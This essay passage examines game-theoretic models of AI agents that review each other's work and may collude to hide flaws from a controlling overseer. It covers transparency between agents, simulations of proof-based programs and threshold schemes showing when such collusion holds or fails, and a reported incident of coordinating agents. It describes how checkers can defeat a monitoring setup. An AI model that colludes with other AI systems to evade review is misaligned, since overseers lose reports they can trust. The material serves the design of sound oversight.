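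Hidden rewards are usually favours rather than money. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in a French public accounting office and the state tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their employees. Long relationships make favours easier to exchange, and Tirole thinks organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts partly to prevent collusion. A controller could similarly pair its agents at random and erase their memories after each review. But this would not stop two DupocBots from colluding, because they cooperate in a single encounter without any past or future favours.

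A supervisor can also collude with agents by not monitoring them. Bac and Kucuksenel's *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (2006) extends Tirole's model to agents who reward the supervisor for this in advance. The supervisor then has no findings to lie about, so a controller that only checks whether reports are truthful would miss the collusion. To detect it, the controller would have to plant flaws in the work and see whether the supervisor finds them.

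### Programs that know only part of their opponent

In the ordinary program game, each program receives its opponent's whole text. Real agents may know much less, such as which company made the other agent or how it answered a few questions. To model this *partial transparency*, Duclaux and colleagues replace the text with a belief, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be.

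A *transparency map* τ determines which belief each program produces in its opponent. If the players submit p and q, the first player's payoff is

U₁(p, q) = u₁(p(τ(q)), q(τ(p))).

The map can also differ between the two players. If it gives every program the same belief, the programs learn nothing and the players are playing the base game. If every belief is certain and correct, the result is the ordinary program game. Duclaux and colleagues let a designer choose the amount of transparency, which earlier work took as given.

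In the experiments, a program that is uncertain about its opponent adds up the probabilities of all the opponents it would cooperate with if it were certain of them. It cooperates if the total reaches a fixed *caution level*. Suppose a version of DupocBot that follows this rule assigns probability 0.7 to facing DupocBot and 0.3 to facing DefectBot. Its total is 0.7, so it cooperates at a caution level of 0.6 but defects at 0.8. Unlike the original DupocBot, this version can be exploited. At a caution level of 0.6, it gets −1 if its opponent is actually DefectBot.

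### Information that does not help agents collude

Some kinds of information cannot support collusion. Duclaux and colleagues say a player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always change its program's action without changing what the opponent sees. More exactly, for every program the player might submit, every belief it might receive and every action, there is another program that produces the same belief in the opponent and takes that action.

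Suppose two reviewers each see only how the other handled 100 sample files. For any program, there is another that handles those files the same way but treats the file under review differently.

Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players have undetectable deviations, the program game has the same equilibrium outcomes as the base game, as long as nobody randomises. In the example with the two reviewers, the proof works as follows:

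1. Suppose that there is an equilibrium in which both programs stay silent.
2. The first player can replace its program with a lookalike that reports.
3. The second program receives the same belief as before, so it still stays silent.
4. The first player now gets 3 instead of 2, so the original pair was not an equilibrium.

The same argument rules out any outcome in which a player's action is not a best response to the other's. Conversely, constant programs that play an equilibrium of the base game remain in equilibrium. The proof doesn't cover players who choose their programs at random, because such an opponent can produce several beliefs, and the definition guarantees a lookalike with the right action for only one of them.

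In the Prisoner's Dilemma, hiding one of the two agents from the other is enough to make both report. The argument applies to each player separately, so if only the first can deviate undetected, it reports in every equilibrium of this kind. The second player would then get −1 by staying silent and can secure 0 by always reporting, so it reports too. A controller could therefore let a checker read everything about the agent it checks, as long as the agent can't tell what the checker will do.

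The theorem depends on what the information reveals about behaviour, not on how much information there is. Two agents that know each other's developer, size and programming language may still be unable to collude if an agent could act differently without changing any of these. A single fact can be enough for collusion if it changes whenever the agent's behaviour changes.

The theorem also assumes that each player can choose its program separately. Two copies of the same language model can't do this, because retraining the model changes both. Agents may also reason that a similar agent will probably choose as they do. Kundu and colleagues have a theory of such reasoning that considers equilibria in which everyone acts alike. At zero similarity these are the usual equilibria, but when similarity is high enough, full cooperation can be the only one. Similar agents that reason this way might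 stay silent even if neither could detect a change in the other.

### Eight programs that read each other

Duclaux and colleagues also studied which programs succeed when players can choose from these eight:

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
| DefectBot | Always defects |
| TitForTatBot | Does what the opponent does against CooperateBot |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what the opponent does against DefectBot |
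| OBot | Cooperates if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent |
| DupocBot | Cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with it |
| CupodBot | Defects if it finds a proof that the opponent defects against it |

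With full transparency and the standard payoffs, they found 21 *extreme* equilibria, the corner points that generate all the others by mixing. The 21 fall into three groups.

| Group | Extreme equilibria | Probability of mutual cooperation | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | 1 | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| Full defection | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players use DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. DupocBot protects the more trusting programs from exploitation. For instance, suppose a player submits CooperateBot two thirds of the time and DupocBot otherwise. DefectBot gets 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against DupocBot, an average of 2. This is no more than a cooperative program gets, so the opponent has no reason to switch to DefectBot. If CooperateBot were any more common, DefectBot would do better than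 a cooperative program.

The researchers simulated 1,000 populations with random initial shares of the eight programs to see which equilibrium each would reach. Programs with above-average payoffs became more common, and the others became rarer. All 1,000 populations reached full cooperation. In 955 of them, CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot survived together. DupocBot survived in every population, with a final share of at least 15%.

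Full defection is also an equilibrium, but a small group of DupocBots can spread in a population of DefectBots, just as CliqueBots can. So a controller that relies on the agents to report each other would find that this check fails in every simulated population.

### How much the agents have to know

In the next experiment, Duclaux and colleagues gave the same programs less information. They used two kinds of signal that assign higher probabilities to programs resembling the actual opponent. The *behavioural* signal compares two programs by counting how many of the eight programs they treat differently. The *syntactic* signal counts the edits needed to turn the structure of one program's code into the other's.

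They measured transparency by the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average. With eight equally likely programs, identifying the opponent takes three yes-or-no answers, so a transparency of ⅓ corresponds to one answer. The table shows the lowest transparency at which they found a fully cooperative equilibrium.

| Caution level | Behavioural signal | Syntactic signal |
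|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At and above these thresholds, every simulated population reached full cooperation, although full defection was still an equilibrium. Below them, nearly all populations ended in full defection. For example, with the behavioural signal and a caution level of 0.8, all populations cooperate fully at a transparency of 0.48, but every equilibrium leads to mutual defection at 0.47. In this case, reducing transparency from 0.9 to 0.5 would leave the agents colluding, while reducing it to 0.47 would end the collusion.

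The exceptions occur in three narrow ranges of the behavioural signal: at a transparency of 0.03 with a caution level of 0.7, from 0.13 to 0.15 with a caution level of 0.8, and from 0.34 to 0.37 with a caution level of 0.9. In these ranges, the populations cycle indefinitely among CupodBot, DupocBot, EBot and TitForTatBot, and both players cooperate in about 20% of encounters.

The thresholds depend on how the programs use their beliefs. At any transparency above zero, both signals give the actual opponent a higher probability than any other program. A program that assumed it was facing the most likely opponent would therefore always be right, but these programs add up probabilities instead. A program could also cooperate only when it receives the belief that its own text produces. If no other program produced that belief, this program would work like CliqueBot, even at very low transparency.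 Real signals are noisier, but the example shows that more capable agents may be able to collude with less information than the table suggests.

The theorem about undetectable deviations doesn't explain the defection below the thresholds. Each of the eight programs produces a different belief unless transparency is zero, so every change of program is detectable in principle. The programs defect because they require stronger evidence to cooperate.

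### How far the experiments generalise

The researchers chose the eight programs by hand, and a different selection can change the results. They repeated the full-transparency analysis after adding two "troll" programs, one of which defects only against DupocBot's exact text and cooperates with every other program, including DefectBot. The share of populations in which full cooperation emerged fell from 100% to 97.5%, then returned to 100% when the researchers added two more proof-based programs, including CIMCIC.

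The results also depend on the convention for undecided matches. Of the eight programs, this affects only the pairs DupocBot with DBot and DupocBot with EBot. The main analysis assumes that DupocBot can't find the proof it needs. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation with full transparency. With partial transparency, the higher caution levels no longer have a single threshold. Some cooperative equilibria appear at low transparency, disappear as transparency rises and then return. A controller could then make collusion possible by reducing transparency.

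Duclaux and colleagues expect transparency to have a similar effect on advanced language models, but their experiments don't test this. An August 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes the Hugging Face incident of that July, in which many OpenAI agents coordinated. The incident doesn't test the theory either, because nobody varied what the agents knew about one another.

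### A single number can be enough

Agents may need to know very little about one another to cooperate. In an earlier model, from *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, each program receives only one number, which measures how different the two programs are. In the paper's main example, each player chooses a threshold, and its program cooperates if the number is at most that threshold. The number is the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program.

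If both players choose a threshold of 1, both programs always cooperate. Suppose that the first player lowers its threshold by d, where d is at most ½. Its own program now cooperates with probability 1 − 2d and the other with probability 1 − d. With the standard payoffs, the first player gets

3(1 − d) − (1 − 2d) = 2 − d.

The first program therefore loses by defecting more often. For example, at d = 0.1 it defects 20% of the time and gains 0.2, but it loses 0.3 because the opponent defects 10% of the time. Raising the threshold doesn't help either, because the first program already cooperates every time and the opponent would cooperate less.

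Oesterheld and colleagues also proved a folk theorem, which says that with a suitable measure of difference, a single number can support every outcome that gives each player at least its minimax value. The number can be just 0 if both players submit the agreed programs and 1 otherwise, with each program punishing the other player when it receives a 1. This is the same comparison CliqueBot makes, but whoever supplies the number carries it out. A controller that wants to prevent collusion therefore can't rely on keeping the messages between its agents short. If the number is always the same, however, only the equilibria of the base game remain.

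Agents may still have trouble finding a cooperative equilibrium. When Oesterheld and colleagues started with random neural networks and trained each in turn to respond to the other, the networks usually ended up defecting. They learned to cooperate partially if the researchers first trained them to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents. The training method may therefore matter as much as what the agents can see.

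### Agents that fear their plans will leak

Agents may also stay silent because they think others can detect their plans. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, give the example of two companies that are each deciding whether to sue the other. Each has to discuss its plan with its board, and if a plan to sue leaks, the other company will sue too. Suing earns a company r, and being sued costs it p. If a plan leaks with probability ε and εp is greater than r, a company that otherwise expects not to be sued loses by planning to sue.

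A coding agent that plans to report gets 3 if its plan stays secret and 0 if the other agent learns of it and reports too. If the other agent learns of the plan with probability ε, the average payoff is 3(1 − ε), which is less than the 2 from staying silent when ε is above one third. *Translucent Players* (2016) uses this kind of reasoning to explain why people cooperate in social dilemmas.

Halpern and Pass require only that players have beliefs about what would happen if they changed their own plans, not that they see each other's programs. An agent may therefore stay silent because it wrongly believes its plans are visible. A controller has to pay attention to what its agents believe about one another, as well as what they can see.

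Halpern and Pass also identified actions that are irrational regardless of what players believe about leaks. An action is *minimax dominated* if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of another action. Silence is not minimax dominated here, because it can yield 2 and reporting can yield 0. A bonus above 3 would make silence minimax dominated, but it would also reward the agents for planting flaws.

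The controller can instead make leaks less useful. Knowing what one agent plans to report helps the other only if it can still respond. If the controller collects both reports at the same time and allows no changes afterwards, the agents have much less chance to respond.

### Different owners and a single controller

When agents have different owners, the argument for letting them read one another is strong. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each owner gets 0 if the agents can't learn anything about each other and can get 2 if they can. Neither owner can get the 2 alone, since neither controls both agents.

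The owners may not need to share all their code. Doing so can reveal secrets, and it allows many equilibria with unequal payoffs. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that a similarity score can avoid the second problem in symmetric games where each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma here. If the score meets certain conditions, the best equilibrium is unique and gives both players the same payoff. The owners still have to trust whoever calculates the score.

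However, an agreement between the owners can harm other people. If two shops' pricing programs read each other's code and keep prices high, both shops gain at their customers' expense. The game between the shops leaves out the customers' payoffs, so both owners wanting openness doesn't show that it is beneficial overall.

A single controller has the strongest reason to keep its agents from reading one another when they are supposed to check each other. It doesn't need them to trust each other, and any information that helps them predict each other's reports may help them stay silent. But agents that work together on a task may need the same kind of information. For example, two route planners that share a loading dock will do better if each knows when the other will use it.

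The controller can let the planners share their schedules while using a separate agent to review their routes. The reviewer can read the planners' code, but the planners should not be able to read the reviewer's code or test how it responds. The reviewer should also be a different model, since a planner may be able to predict a copy of itself without seeing any code.

A controller can prevent its agents from reading one another while still reading all of them itself. But this secrecy conflicts with openness towards the public. If a developer publishes its reviewer's code and instructions for outsiders to inspect, the agents under review may be able to read them too. The developer could instead let independent auditors inspect the reviewer in private, but the public would then have to trust the auditors.
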